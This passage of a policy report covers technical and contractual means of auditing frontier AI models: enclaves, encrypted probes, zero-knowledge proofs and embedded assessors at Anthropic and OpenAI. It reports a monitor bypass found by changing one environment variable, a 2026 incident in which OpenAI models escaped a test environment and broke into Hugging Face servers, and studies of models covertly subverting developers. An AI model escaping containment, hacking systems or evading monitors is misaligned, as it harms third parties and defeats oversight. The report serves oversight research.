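Pour Demain's test of vLLM-Lens on GLM-5.1, which used eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, comes closer to an activation audit. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company sells such enclaves, the enclave slowed ordinary text generation by 6.7%, but the slowdown was 33.4% with activation capture.

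An enclave hardly affects the GPU's own calculations. Its cost comes mainly from encrypting the traffic between the processor and the GPU. If a token requires $n$ exchanges and encryption adds a time $c$ to each, the enclave adds about

$$\Delta t \approx n\,c.$$

A server that replays recorded instructions keeps $n$ small. vLLM-Lens turns recording off, so the processor has to send hundreds of operations per token one by one. McCann-Sayles and Verma's timings for another, unnamed model fit this explanation. The enclave added 0.049 seconds to a task with recording and 0.601 seconds with vLLM-Lens, about 12 times as much. With recording off and no capture, the slowdown was already 33.1%.

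The summary gives a range of 33% to 38% for GLM-5.1, but the 38% appears to belong to the unnamed model. These percentages compare capture inside an enclave with capture outside one. With capture inside an enclave, the unnamed model took nearly five times as long as it did on an ordinary server that records its operations but captures nothing.

Other measurements suggest that enclaves will sometimes slow ordinary inference more than they did for GLM-5.1. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found slowdowns below 7% for typical use on the generation that includes the H100. Phala, another seller of enclave services, reports larger slowdowns on the newer B300. The B300 finishes its calculations faster, so encrypted transfers take up a larger share of the total time.

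| Workload | GPUs | Slowdown from the enclave | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical text generation | Hopper generation | Under 7% | Zhu and colleagues |
| GLM-5.1, text generation | Eight H200 | 6.7% | McCann-Sayles and Verma |
| GLM-5.1, with activation capture | Eight H200 | 33.4% | McCann-Sayles and Verma |
| Dense models, text generation | B300 | 13–22% | Phala |
| Mixture-of-experts models | B300 | Up to 25% | Phala |

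There is little evidence for large models on several GPUs. Tinfoil (2026), McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, looked for earlier public measurements and found only one study of more than one Hopper GPU, and that study used emulated drivers. Most figures in the table come from companies that sell enclaves, though they have little reason to exaggerate a slowdown.

A third more computing time would matter little for most audits. It would lengthen the UK institute's lie-detection test from four and a half minutes to about six. The delay would matter more when training a sparse autoencoder on billions of tokens, but better tools could reduce it. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning recording off only for the layers under study. IBM's plug-in, which makes capture part of the recording, might avoid most of the slowdown, but it would need testing inside an enclave.

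### Linking an audit to the model that users get

The model an auditor examines in an enclave may not be the one users talk to. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to prevent this. The developer and the auditor load the model, the test code and the test data into an enclave, which runs the tests and produces a single overall result. The enclave hashes each input and signs a statement linking the hashes to the result, and the statement goes into a public log.

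Later, the developer serves the model to users from another enclave. That enclave hashes the weights it has loaded and won't run if the hash doesn't match the log. Users can check the match themselves without seeing the weights or the test questions. The enclave can also sign each answer, so a user who receives a harmful one can prove to a regulator that it came from the audited model.

The researchers built a prototype with Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's enclave system, which didn't include a GPU. They had to round the weights to four bits to make the model fit. They then ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. On general-knowledge questions, the rounded model got 51.4% right, compared with 58.9% for a more precise version on a GPU. The two versions gave toxic answers at about the same rate, 2.4% and 2.6%. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, and the GPU produced 202.

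In the paper's price table, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 with the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the GPU. The paper gives the ratio as 21.7, but that is the table's figure for an ordinary processor without an enclave. The extra cost comes mostly from not using a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expect a production version with a suitable GPU to cost about five times as much as ordinary inference. The measurements on NVIDIA's hardware suggest that it could cost much less.

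The prototype ran ordinary benchmarks, but the same signed statement could cover an activation audit. The test code would include the probe, and the result might be the share of replies that the probe flagged. The statement would then show whether the activations came from the model that users get, which secrecy alone can't show. It wouldn't show this if the developer audited a rounded model but served the full one. The protocol allows that if an enclave did the rounding, but a gap of 7.5 percentage points on one benchmark is a good reason to repeat the audit on the full model.

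### Putting the auditor in a box

A language model inside the enclave can also act as the auditor. In this design, called an auditor in a box, an open model reads material that one side can't show the other and returns a narrow verdict. Both sides agree beforehand on the model, its instructions and the form of the answer. An open-source prototype runs simple checks in a real enclave.

Running a model in an enclave could fill a gap in the lie-detection audit. If the developer runs a probe on real conversations and reports that it flagged 40 of them, the auditor can't tell whether those replies were lies without reading them. The enclave model could read all 40, judge whether each reply was a lie, and release only the total number of lies. It could also label a sparse autoencoder's features. The model should choose each label from a fixed list, because a label in its own words might repeat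 a user's name or illness.

Using an open model lets both sides inspect it and makes it harder for either to plant a model that hides messages in its verdicts. But the developer can test text on a copy until it finds some that reliably produces the verdict it wants. The auditor could reduce this risk by choosing the model after the developer has committed to the data, or by using several models and taking a majority vote.

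The model will also make honest mistakes. The developer should be able to appeal by submitting more context, which the model reads inside the enclave under instructions that both sides have approved. A log of every appeal would show whether the developer had a few mistakes corrected or kept appealing until one appeal succeeded.

Even a correct verdict covers only the data that went into the enclave. If the developer leaves out the worst conversations, the enclave will still process the rest correctly.

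### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves, often by measuring small effects of a computation, such as its timing. Manufacturers can fix many of these weaknesses with new firmware. Attestation includes the firmware version, so an auditor can refuse to use a machine without the fix.

Physical attacks are harder to fix. In 2025 several academic teams published attacks that need physical access to the machine but only cheap equipment, in some cases under $1,000. They placed a small circuit board between the processor and its memory and recorded or redirected the encrypted data. In the affected chips, the same data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted pattern, so an attacker who sees enough patterns can work out what some of them stand for. The researchers recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves, including keys that sign Intel's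 attestation reports. Intel and AMD replied that they don't design these products to resist such attacks.

A stolen signing key is worse than one leaked prompt, because whoever has it can produce a valid report for a machine with no protection. The auditor would see all the expected measurements and send the prompts to the attacker. The key can come from a different machine than the one the auditor thinks they are using. Agreeing in advance on which chips may take part would help against keys stolen from other chips, but not if the attacker controls one of the agreed chips.

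France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, similarly concludes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology as a whole is useful as an extra layer of defence but not secure enough against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. It advises users who face this threat to use dedicated hardware instead of shared machines run by a provider they can't trust. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that the physical security of current enclaves isn't designed to protect against untrusted operators.

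Security therefore depends heavily on who has physical access to the machine. A developer that hosts it could attack it to get the auditor's prompts. If a neutral company hosts it, both sides' secrets depend on that company's locks, cameras and employees. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite advice from the research organisation RAND that enclaves holding the weights of especially dangerous models should include protection against physical attacks. The 2025 attacks suggest that current server chips don't meet that standard unless they are kept in a well-guarded building.

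Schnabl and colleagues point out that running the same audit in enclaves on different manufacturers' hardware makes the result more trustworthy, since an attacker would have to falsify all of them. But it also makes the secrets less safe, because breaking any one enclave would expose the weights and the questions.

An enclave still helps against accidental logging and casual snooping by administrators, which are probably more common than a company fitting a circuit board to its own server to steal test questions. An attack like that takes planning and could become a scandal if an employee reported it.

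### Leaks through permitted outputs

An enclave does not limit what the approved program sends out. If that program returns every activation from one layer for a user's prompt, the auditor can still recover the prompt with SipIt. The attestation would be valid and would confirm that the code exported the activations as both sides had agreed.

This mattered little in the Gemini tests, where AVERI already had the prompts and received the same kind of answers as any customer. In an activation audit, the output may be the most sensitive part, so the enclave must also control what leaves it. Releasing a single result, as in *Attestable Audits*, is a good approach as long as the limits on output cover the whole audit.

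Some information also leaks without anyone approving it. The host can see when encrypted messages are sent and how large they are. A longer message suggests a longer answer, and the time the GPU spends on a prompt roughly indicates the prompt's length. Error messages can easily leak text too, because a program that crashes may print what it was processing. The agreed program can avoid most of this by padding every result to the same size, releasing all results together at a fixed time, and replacing detailed error messages with a single code.

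## Cryptographic methods that compute on hidden data

An enclave protects secrets only while its hardware is secure. Cryptography relies on mathematics instead, and three methods would be useful in an activation audit. Homomorphic encryption lets a developer apply an auditor's probe to an activation without seeing the probe. In secure multi-party computation, the two sides split their numbers into random-looking parts and calculate with those. A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer show that an activation came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights. All three are practical for a linear probe, but running a whole language model this way, or proving that it ran correctly, takes a lot of computation.

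### An encrypted probe

Suppose an auditor has a probe $w = (2, -1, 3)$ and a developer has the activation $a = (4, 5, 1)$ from a toy model of width 3. The probe's score is $2 \cdot 4 - 1 \cdot 5 + 3 \cdot 1 = 6$. The developer is willing to reveal the score but not the activation, and the auditor doesn't want to reveal the probe.

In a toy version of homomorphic encryption, the auditor picks a secret key, say 1,001, and adds a random multiple of it to each weight:

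$$2 + 7 \cdot 1001 = 7009, \qquad -1 + 3 \cdot 1001 = 3002, \qquad 3 + 5 \cdot 1001 = 5008.$$

The developer receives only the three large numbers, multiplies them by the activation and adds the results:

$$4 \cdot 7009 + 5 \cdot 3002 + 1 \cdot 5008 = 48{,}054.$$

The auditor divides by 1,001 and keeps the remainder, which is 6. This works because the multiples of 1,001 add up to another multiple of 1,001, which the division removes.

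The toy version is easy to break, so real schemes use much larger keys and mix random noise into every encrypted number. The toy version also leaks information about the activation to the auditor. The auditor used 7, 3 and 5 multiples of 1,001 in the encryption, and the returned number contains 48, so the auditor also learns that $7a_1 + 3a_2 + 5a_3 = 48$. A developer therefore has to randomise the result before returning it. Software for encrypted language models may not do this. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) protects the client's prompt but treats the server's weights as public. In a probe audit, the developer's activation takes the place of those weights, so it might not be protected.

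Current systems for language models mostly use the CKKS scheme, which handles decimal numbers approximately and packs thousands of them into one encrypted block. Each successive multiplication uses up part of the block's capacity. When the capacity runs out, the server has to refresh the block with a slow operation called bootstrapping. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang et al., 2026) reports that this took 18.8 milliseconds on one H100 GPU. A language model needs many refreshes because it consists of long chains of multiplications. A linear probe needs only one multiplication, after which the developer can add up 4,096 products in 12 rounds of shifting a copy of the block and adding it back. The probe therefore needs no bootstrapping and should take less time than a single refresh.

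### What a single score can give away

Encryption also stops the developer from checking what the probe does. If the auditor encrypts $(1, 0, 0)$, the score is 4, the first number in the activation. An auditor can read a whole activation of width 4,096 with 4,096 such probes. The developer can't refuse them because they look like any other encrypted probe.

Limiting the number of probes isn't enough either. The probe $(1,\; 1{,}000,\; 1{,}000{,}000)$ gives a score of 1,005,004, from which the auditor can read off all three numbers. Real activations aren't small whole numbers, but a sufficiently precise score can still encode several of them.

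As with an enclave, outputs still need limits, which are harder to enforce here because the developer can't read the outputs. The developer could require the auditor to commit to one probe for the whole audit and to prove, without revealing it, that its length is at most one. The developer could then add a little noise to each encrypted score, which takes one addition. The noise would hide the score's fine digits, and the length limit would stop the auditor from scaling up the probe until the noise no longer mattered.

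### Splitting the numbers between two parties

Multi-party computation can reach the same score without either side holding the other's encrypted data. In a simple version, a helper who knows neither secret sends the auditor a random vector $r = (3, 6, -2)$ and the developer another, $s = (-1, 2, 5)$. The product $r \cdot s$ is −1, which the helper splits at random into 4 for the auditor and −5 for the developer. The auditor then sends $w + r = (5, 5, 1)$ to the developer, who sends back $a + s = (3, 7, 6)$. Each side now calculates its share of the score:

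$$\text{auditor: } w \cdot (a+s) + 4 = 21, \qquad \text{developer: } -(w+r) \cdot s - 5 = -15.$$

The shares add up to 6. In a real system, the random numbers come from a fixed range that wraps around like a clock, so a masked vector reveals nothing about the original.

The two sides can keep calculating with their shares instead of adding them immediately. For example, they can compare the hidden scores of 2,000 conversations with a threshold and reveal only how many exceeded it. A probe like $(1, 0, 0)$ then gives the auditor one count instead of 2,000 exact numbers. Homomorphic encryption could produce the same count, but comparisons are awkward in CKKS, which has to approximate them with additions and multiplications.

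The main drawbacks of multi-party computation are the communication it requires and the trust it depends on. According to Fan and colleagues, such systems generally need many rounds of messages and large transfers, and they rely on assumptions such as the parties not colluding. In the example, a dishonest helper could give $s$ to the auditor, who would subtract it from $(3, 7, 6)$ to recover the activation. A linear probe needs little communication, since two masked vectors of width 4,096, at eight bytes per number, take up about 65 kilobytes per conversation. Running a whole model is much harder. PUMA, an older multi-party system, needed about five minutes to run Llama 7B, according to the title of its paper as listed in the references of *Cachemir* (2026).

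### Proving where an activation came from

Neither method described so far stops the developer from cheating. A developer who applied the encrypted probe to $(0, 0, 0)$ instead of the real activation would return a score of 0, and the auditor couldn't tell. A zero-knowledge proof can rule this out.

The developer begins by publishing a commitment to the weights, a kind of fingerprint that fixes them without revealing them. They run the prompt and commit to every number the model calculates along the way. Each step of the model gives an equation that these numbers must satisfy. Write $e_i$ for the difference between the two sides of equation $i$, which is zero if the developer did that step correctly. Instead of checking every equation, the auditor picks a random number $r$, and the developer has to show that

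$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i\, r^i = 0.$$

If even one $e_i$ is not zero, this is a polynomial of degree at most $n$, so at most $n$ values of $r$ will hide the error. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) counts about 600 billion committed numbers for one run of 16,384 tokens through a model with 32 billion weights. With a trillion equations and $2^{124}$ possible values of $r$, an error would go unnoticed less than once in $10^{25}$ attempts. The developer commits to the numbers before learning $r$, so it can't adjust them to suit $r$. Random masks keep the auditor from learning anything else about the numbers. Real systems use more efficient checks, and they usually derive $r$ from a hash of the commitments, so no auditor has to be online.

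*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) introduced ZkAudit, an early protocol for applying such proofs to audits. First, the developer commits to the training data and weights, for example by publishing hashes, and proves that honest training on that data produced those weights. Then an auditor sends a function of the data and weights, and the developer returns its result with a proof. The function could run 2,000 prompts through the model, apply a probe at one layer and count the high scores.

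ZkAudit hides the weights but reveals the architecture. It also can't detect whether someone manipulated the training data before the developer committed to it. An activation audit could skip the proof of training. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), training is orders of magnitude more complex to prove than a single run of the model.

Proving only the probe's score would take very little computation. On Olmo 3 7B, the probe needs 4,096 multiplications, while the model needs about seven billion for each token. But that proof would show only that the developer applied the probe correctly to some activation. To show that the activation came from the model, the developer has to prove the computation in every layer up to the one the probe reads. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer in separate pieces of under four kilobytes, which would suit an audit of an early or middle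 layer, but its tests covered widths of only 64 to 768.

### What a whole model costs

You et al. ran Llama 3 8B on 128 encrypted tokens in 94.5 seconds on one H100. Fan et al. had needed almost four times as long on the same type of GPU. The same run without encryption takes roughly a hundredth of a second, so encryption makes it about 10,000 times slower.

Proofs have improved even more. FlashProve, which Anthropic built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, can prove that replies came from Llama 4 Maverick, an open mixture-of-experts model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that one H100 proves about 110 tokens a second. Proving 1,000 tokens from this model previously took 14.3 hours, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's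 FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

| Task | Model | Tokens | Hardware | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run on an encrypted prompt | Llama 3 8B | 128 | One H100 | 366.4 s | Fan and colleagues |
| Run on an encrypted prompt | Llama 3 8B | 128 | One H100 | 94.5 s | You and colleagues |
| Run on an encrypted prompt | Llama 3 8B | 128 | Eight RTX PRO 6000 | 21.6 s | You and colleagues |
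| Zero-knowledge proof | Llama 4 Maverick | 1,024 | One H100 | About 9 s on average, in batches | Pogorelec |
| Proof without zero knowledge | Qwen2.5 32B | 4,096 | One RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | Solberg |

At these speeds, an auditor could run 2,000 short prompts encrypted through Llama 3 8B in a little over two days on one H100, while keeping the test questions secret. But the published times cover only processing the prompt. The model would need another encrypted pass for every token of its reply, and frontier models are much larger than 8 billion weights. In Fan and colleagues' setup, the client looks up the embeddings before encrypting them, so the auditor would need the embedding matrix, which a developer of a closed model would want to keep private.

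With FlashProve, proving 2,000 requests of 1,024 tokens would take about five hours on one H100. The developer first takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights. Each proof is about 19 megabytes, and the auditor can check it in 17 seconds on an ordinary processor without seeing the weights. Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as much, and Solberg puts the price of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. But Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable is better suited to audits of open models.

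Proving time may grow more slowly than model size. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a proof for 512 tokens took only 8.3 times as long for a model with 104 times as many weights, although committing to each billion weights took over two minutes. On mid-sized models, more than half of the proving time went to the softmax in attention, and that time depends on the length of the text and the number of attention heads.

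A developer can avoid most of the computation by proving less. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), committing to all of a model's activations takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388.3 seconds for a full proof of Llama 2 7B with an older system. The auditor then asks to see selected activations and checks the calculations that connect them. A developer who makes large substitutions risks being caught, but every check reveals real activations and weights to the auditor. An enclave also requires far less computation than a full proof, provided both sides trust the hardware. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge audits for occasional checks that must not depend on trusted hardware and that others may want to verify again later.

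FlashProve and Sable prove which tokens a model produced, but neither gives an auditor activations or probe scores. Their proofs already cover the activations as intermediate results, so adding a probe score should take little extra computation. Nobody appears to have tested this on a large model.

### The proven model and the model users get

A proof could show an auditor that the model behind a published commitment produced certain activations. For now, that model is usually a slightly altered copy of the one the company runs. Ordinary models use floating-point numbers, whose rounding depends on details such as how many requests the server processes together, so Sable and FlashProve prove a version that uses only integers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 32B chose the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in encyclopedia text. Solberg reports agreement of 93.2% and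 90.6% for FlashProve on two sets of text. A probe trained on the original might still work on the copy, but the auditor should compare its scores on both before relying on the proof.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) proposes proving the original instead. The server runs normally while hooks record its intermediate results, and the developer later proves a random sample of the steps, allowing for rounding errors. This gives a weaker guarantee. At the default settings, a developer could get just under half of the computation wrong without being certain to fail. Lowering that threshold from half to a tenth would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation. The prototype took 450 seconds of GPU time on a model with 0.6 billion weights, and the zero-knowledge argument for that version is incomplete.

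Even with a perfect proof about the original model, the company could still serve users a different one, as it could after an audit in an enclave. Beers and Toner (2025) mentioned that future audit tools might prevent such swaps. To rule them out, the company would have to prove that its replies to real users came from the model fixed by the same commitment. This is the intended use of provable inference in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026).

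Proving every reply would be far too expensive, but an auditor could select a few at random after the company has committed to all of them. If another model wrote a fraction $f$ of the replies and the auditor checks $k$, the chance of selecting at least one of those replies is

$$1 - (1-f)^k.$$

With $f = 1\%$ and $k = 300$, this is about 95%. At FlashProve's overhead, proving one reply in a thousand would add 7% to 9% to the company's GPU time. But the proof would have to cover the whole reply, and FlashProve checks only one token by default. Its whole-reply option uses a looser test, so a substitute model that usually produces similar words might pass. Sable checks every token exactly, but only if the company serves the whole-number version to its users.

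## Auditors on site, their contracts and the law

Enclaves and encryption limit what an auditor can see. A developer can instead let a few vetted people see sensitive material in its own offices, and rely on supervision and contracts to control what they take away and publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), by Charnock, Williams and colleagues, most of them at GovAI, defines this as access to internal systems, staff and documents comparable to what employees doing similar work have.

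Working on site removes many practical obstacles to an activation audit. An embedded assessor can run a probe on unaltered activations, look up the conversation behind a surprising score, and ask the engineer who wrote the capture code why a result looks odd, all without any file leaving the building. But the assessor sees much of what the developer wants to hide, so protecting that information depends on whom the developer admits and what those people have agreed to.

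### Two short engagements

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit evaluator, carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, this uncovered several unknown weaknesses. In one case, the monitor covered only traffic labeled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the label could be changed by setting a single environment variable. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The assessment didn't concern activations, but even an accurate probe would have missed the same traffic if it relied on that label.

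The next engagement followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the production servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit safety group, investigate the models' behaviour at its offices. Goyal and colleagues describe this as the only external investigation. Three researchers worked for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

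The investigators also had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to leave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The terms were somewhat flexible, though. OpenAI had planned for two days on site but agreed to two more visits when the investigators needed to clarify how the company had built the datasets and address gaps in earlier drafts.

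According to their report, a main motive for the attack was the models' drive to understand how their scorer worked. An investigator with activations could have tested this further, for example by looking for a direction that represents the scorer and steering the model away from it. The team didn't have permission to run the model, so they couldn't capture new activations or steer it.

### METR's team at Anthropic

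After the breach, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host outside reviewers and give them "ongoing access", desks, company laptops, and permissions comparable to those of the company's own risk-assessment teams. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had employee-like access, and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and narrower publication rights.

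Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Amodei had earlier proposed that a developer could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential third-party information, but not a finding because it was unfavourable. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies supply access and tokens.

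"Employee-like access" is a vague term for an activation audit because employees have different permissions. An interpretability researcher at Anthropic routinely works with activations, while an employee who reviews incident reports may never see any. Employees also differ in whether they may read users' conversations. A contract should therefore say which employees' permissions the assessor gets, whether the assessor may capture activations or steer the model, and whether the assessor may do either on users' text.

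### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly promised employee-like access on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Each works on site within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request publication delays. The protocols also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which restrict where assessors may work afterwards.

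| Assessor | Team and schedule | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records |
| Goodfire | Interpretability researchers, publishing as the work progresses | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, through Goodfire's own platform |
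| METR | First of two intended assessments | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents |

A checkpoint is a version of the model saved during training. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its behaviour.

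Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The final report will state what Transluce requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected the conclusions.

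A dispute over access or redactions goes first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI. Transluce can then take it to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings.

The public will get less, because OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will examine at least one such model. Outsiders have no other way to examine these models, so they may lose more from this restriction than from the redactions.

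Apollo's team will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal use and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain publicly how such limits affected its work, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the agreement.

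Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless it establishes the point independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement. (OpenAI calls this statement an "attestation", but it is unrelated to the signed hardware reports that enclaves produce.) If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI if Apollo misunderstands a casual remark, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence most likely to embarrass it.

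The access listed for Apollo, METR and Transluce covers models and records of training, testing and internal use, but not customers' conversations. A leak would therefore mostly expose OpenAI's secrets, unless the training records contain users' text.

### Goodfire and the model's internals

Goodfire's pilot comes closest to an activation audit. In the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says Goodfire will embed interpretability researchers and analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs and to improve alignment.

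This kind of analysis suits on-site work because the activation files are far too large and sensitive to send to another company. Goodfire can train sparse autoencoders where the model runs and take only its conclusions off site.

Researchers who work with a model's activations every day can't avoid learning its width, depth and other design details, and they will remember which methods worked. OpenAI can't redact that knowledge, so it has to rely on confidentiality agreements and cooling-off periods. If OpenAI trains a model on users' conversations, it should remove personal details from passages before Goodfire's researchers read them to label features, or give the researchers text without user data.

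It is less clear that Goodfire is acting as an auditor. Its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and Goodfire declined. The pilot could show that outsiders can safely work with the internals of a closed frontier model, but people who want an independent assessment of that model still need an assessor who reports mainly to them.

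### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Critics say the pilots fall well short of the access Altman promised. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

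Some of the assessors agree. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Apollo considers the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Nightingale's researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result.

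OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and it pointed to the procedure for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's frontier assurance work, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models, which were chosen for their importance to particular safety claims.

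The critics are right about the promise, because ordinary employees don't need the company's approval before talking to a colleague. Mowshowitz reaches the same conclusion, though he is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners for valuable investigations.

A narrow scope can be appropriate if it follows from the auditor's question rather than from what the developer is comfortable showing. An auditor who needs only one late layer to detect lies, for example, should ask for only that layer. Messaging channels are a hard case because they mix safety discussions with personal information and unrelated business plans. An auditor studying activations can probably do without them if the engineers, who know which traffic a probe covers, can answer questions freely.

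### What a redaction clause can remove

The wording of a redaction clause can decide whether an activation audit tells the public anything. Suppose an auditor's draft contains this invented finding:

> A probe at layer 78 of 80 flagged 312 of 10,000 replies. We read 50 of those, and in 31 the model had lied to the user.

Under a narrow clause like the one Amodei proposed, the developer could remove "at layer 78 of 80" as commercially sensitive, and could also remove quotations from users' conversations, but the three counts would stay. The terms of the Hugging Face inquiry let OpenAI redact any non-public information, so under those terms the developer could remove both sentences. Under Transluce's terms, the finding could not appear at all if the model were internal-only.

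METR used an intermediate arrangement for its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Companies shared their most capable internal models and approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, but METR didn't need their approval for the report itself. The published version left out some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers couldn't tell which conclusions were missing evidence.

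Charnock and colleagues recommend giving developers a limited time to correct factual errors and request redactions, while evaluators keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affects a conclusion. They want detailed public reports at least every quarter. They also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings, in which case the public would learn only the assessment's purpose and dates. Such a clause might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but it would also let the company publish good results and withhold bad ones. They ultimately recommend that developers not be able to block findings.

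Publication delays need a limit too. A developer may reasonably want time to fix a security flaw before anyone describes it publicly. There is less reason to delay publishing a finding that a model lies to its users, because such a finding seldom helps an attacker.

### Advice on confidentiality

Much of GovAI's advice comes from industries that already admit inspectors. In US patent cases, for instance, one side's experts may read the other side's source code only on a secured computer at its lawyers' offices. They take no copies, and someone logs every inspection. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable rooms with read-only access to the relevant systems. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar measures for AI developers:

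- company-owned devices, with access only to what the task requires
- logs of the assessor's activity and a quick way to revoke access
- separation from parts of the company that the assessment doesn't cover
- a check of all material before it leaves
- notes that lawyers review or that stay in the custody of a third party.

Some of these controls could compromise the audit. The developer has good reason to check an assessor's notes, which may contain a recovered prompt or a model's width. But the notes also contain the assessor's suspicions, so lawyers who read them every evening could warn the developer which probe to prepare for. Charnock and colleagues warn that too much control over notes and records can undermine an assessment's independence. Leaving the notes with a third party would avoid this if that party checked them only for the kinds of information both sides had agreed not to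 release.

They also point out that courts can override a confidentiality agreement. A US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. An auditor who kept a file of users' activations might likewise have to produce it in a lawsuit, so it is safest for the auditor not to take one away. The contract can require the auditor to notify the developer of any such demand, where the law allows, and to ask the court for protection. It should also bar the developer from suing auditors for good-faith work within the agreed scope, and preserve the auditors' rights as whistleblowers.

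RUSI's taskforce consulted 39 experts, with support from Google. It sorted the security risks of outside access into seven categories: model theft, reconstruction of capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that persists. It classifies access to activations as grey-box. For each risk, it proposes technical, procedural or contractual controls and says whether the developer, the evaluator or both should be responsible. It also recommends that access expire. Most of the categories concern the model rather than its users, so someone setting up an activation audit has to plan for users' privacy separately.

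Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information to only part of the audit team, on site and under a stricter confidentiality agreement. For example, in an activation audit with six assessors, two could read users' conversations while the other four worked with probe scores. They suggest that an AI system could summarise or analyse material too sensitive even for that smaller group. The developer's board and executives would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version. They also want cooling-off periods for auditors who join a developer and for a developer's staff who become auditors.

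### Whether on-site work is safer than remote access

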